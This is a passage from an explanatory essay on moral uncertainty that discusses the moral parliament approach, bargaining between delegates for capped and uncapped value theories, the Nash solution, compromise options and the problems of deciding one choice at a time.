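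In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because any vote for an option it dislikes could be the one that counts. Once the votes are in, however, the agent simply takes the option with the most. (Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but imaginary ones need not.)

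If the parliament must decide only whether to keep 10^14 lives or gamble for 10^18, the delegates have nothing to trade, and the gamble wins when q is above one half. Bargaining becomes useful when there is more than one decision. Suppose the agent faces two choices. In each, it can take 10^14 lives for sure or gamble, with a 1% chance of 10^20 lives in the first choice and a 1% chance of 2 × 10^16 in the second. The capped theory counts at most 10^14 lives from both choices together.

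| Gamble for 10^20? | Gamble for 2 × 10^16? | Expected value if uncapped | Expected value if capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0002 × 10^18 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| Yes | No | 1.0001 × 10^18 | 10^14 |
| No | Yes | 3 × 10^14 | 10^14 |

If each side has half the delegates and they make no deal, each vote is an even lottery. The uncapped side then expects about 5 × 10^17 lives and the capped side about 7.5 × 10^13. Both do better if they agree to take the large gamble and decline the small one. This gives the uncapped side nearly the highest expected value it could get, and the capped side still gets its maximum because a single guaranteed 10^14 lives is enough to reach the cap.

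The capped delegates give up nothing here. If the cap were 2 × 10^14, they would lose about half of what they could have had, and they would want something in return for the deal, such as votes on later decisions. The uncapped delegates would gain by giving up many votes about modest gains to win one about an enormous prize. A bigger prize makes them more eager to win that vote, but it doesn't give them more votes to trade.

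Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) develop the idea using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A standard rule from that theory, the Nash solution, multiplies the sides' gains relative to having no deal and chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying every value on the uncapped theory by a million would also multiply every product by a million, so the choice would stay the same.

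Newberry and Ord think a parliament is also better at finding compromises. Suppose one theory rates options A, B and C at 10, 0 and 4, and another rates them at 0, 10 and 4. An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness will never choose C, whatever her credences and the exchange rate between the theories. Newberry and Ord think C may be the most appropriate choice, because A and B are each barely acceptable on one of the theories.

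But their own voting rule probably wouldn't lead to C. If the sides are equal and one votes for A and the other for B, each has an even chance of 10. That is worth 5, so both would prefer the lottery to a guaranteed 4. More generally, if delegates judge a lottery by its expected value, no lottery between A and B is worse for both sides than C. The delegates would settle on C only if they disliked risk or followed a different voting rule.

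The parliament can also produce the same kind of cycle as separate normalisation, because without deals the option with more credence behind it wins each vote between two options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about bargaining and normalisation, reports a related problem. If a method of this kind never chooses an option that is worse on every theory, and doesn't let a single theory determine every choice, then adding an option that it doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Delegates can also gain by misreporting their values, but because they are imaginary, an agent can stipulate that they are honest.

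Newberry and Ord admit that settling decisions one at a time can produce a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. In the example with two gambles, a parliament that met separately for each choice would miss the deal. Considering all of a lifetime's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could do the calculation, and the agent would have to know in advance which gambles she would face. Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament for decisions where it seems intuitively appropriate, which still allows some of these losses. They regard inconsistency between choices as almost unavoidable for any rule that isn't fanatical, because Beckstead showed in 2013 that the alternatives are recklessness and timidity.
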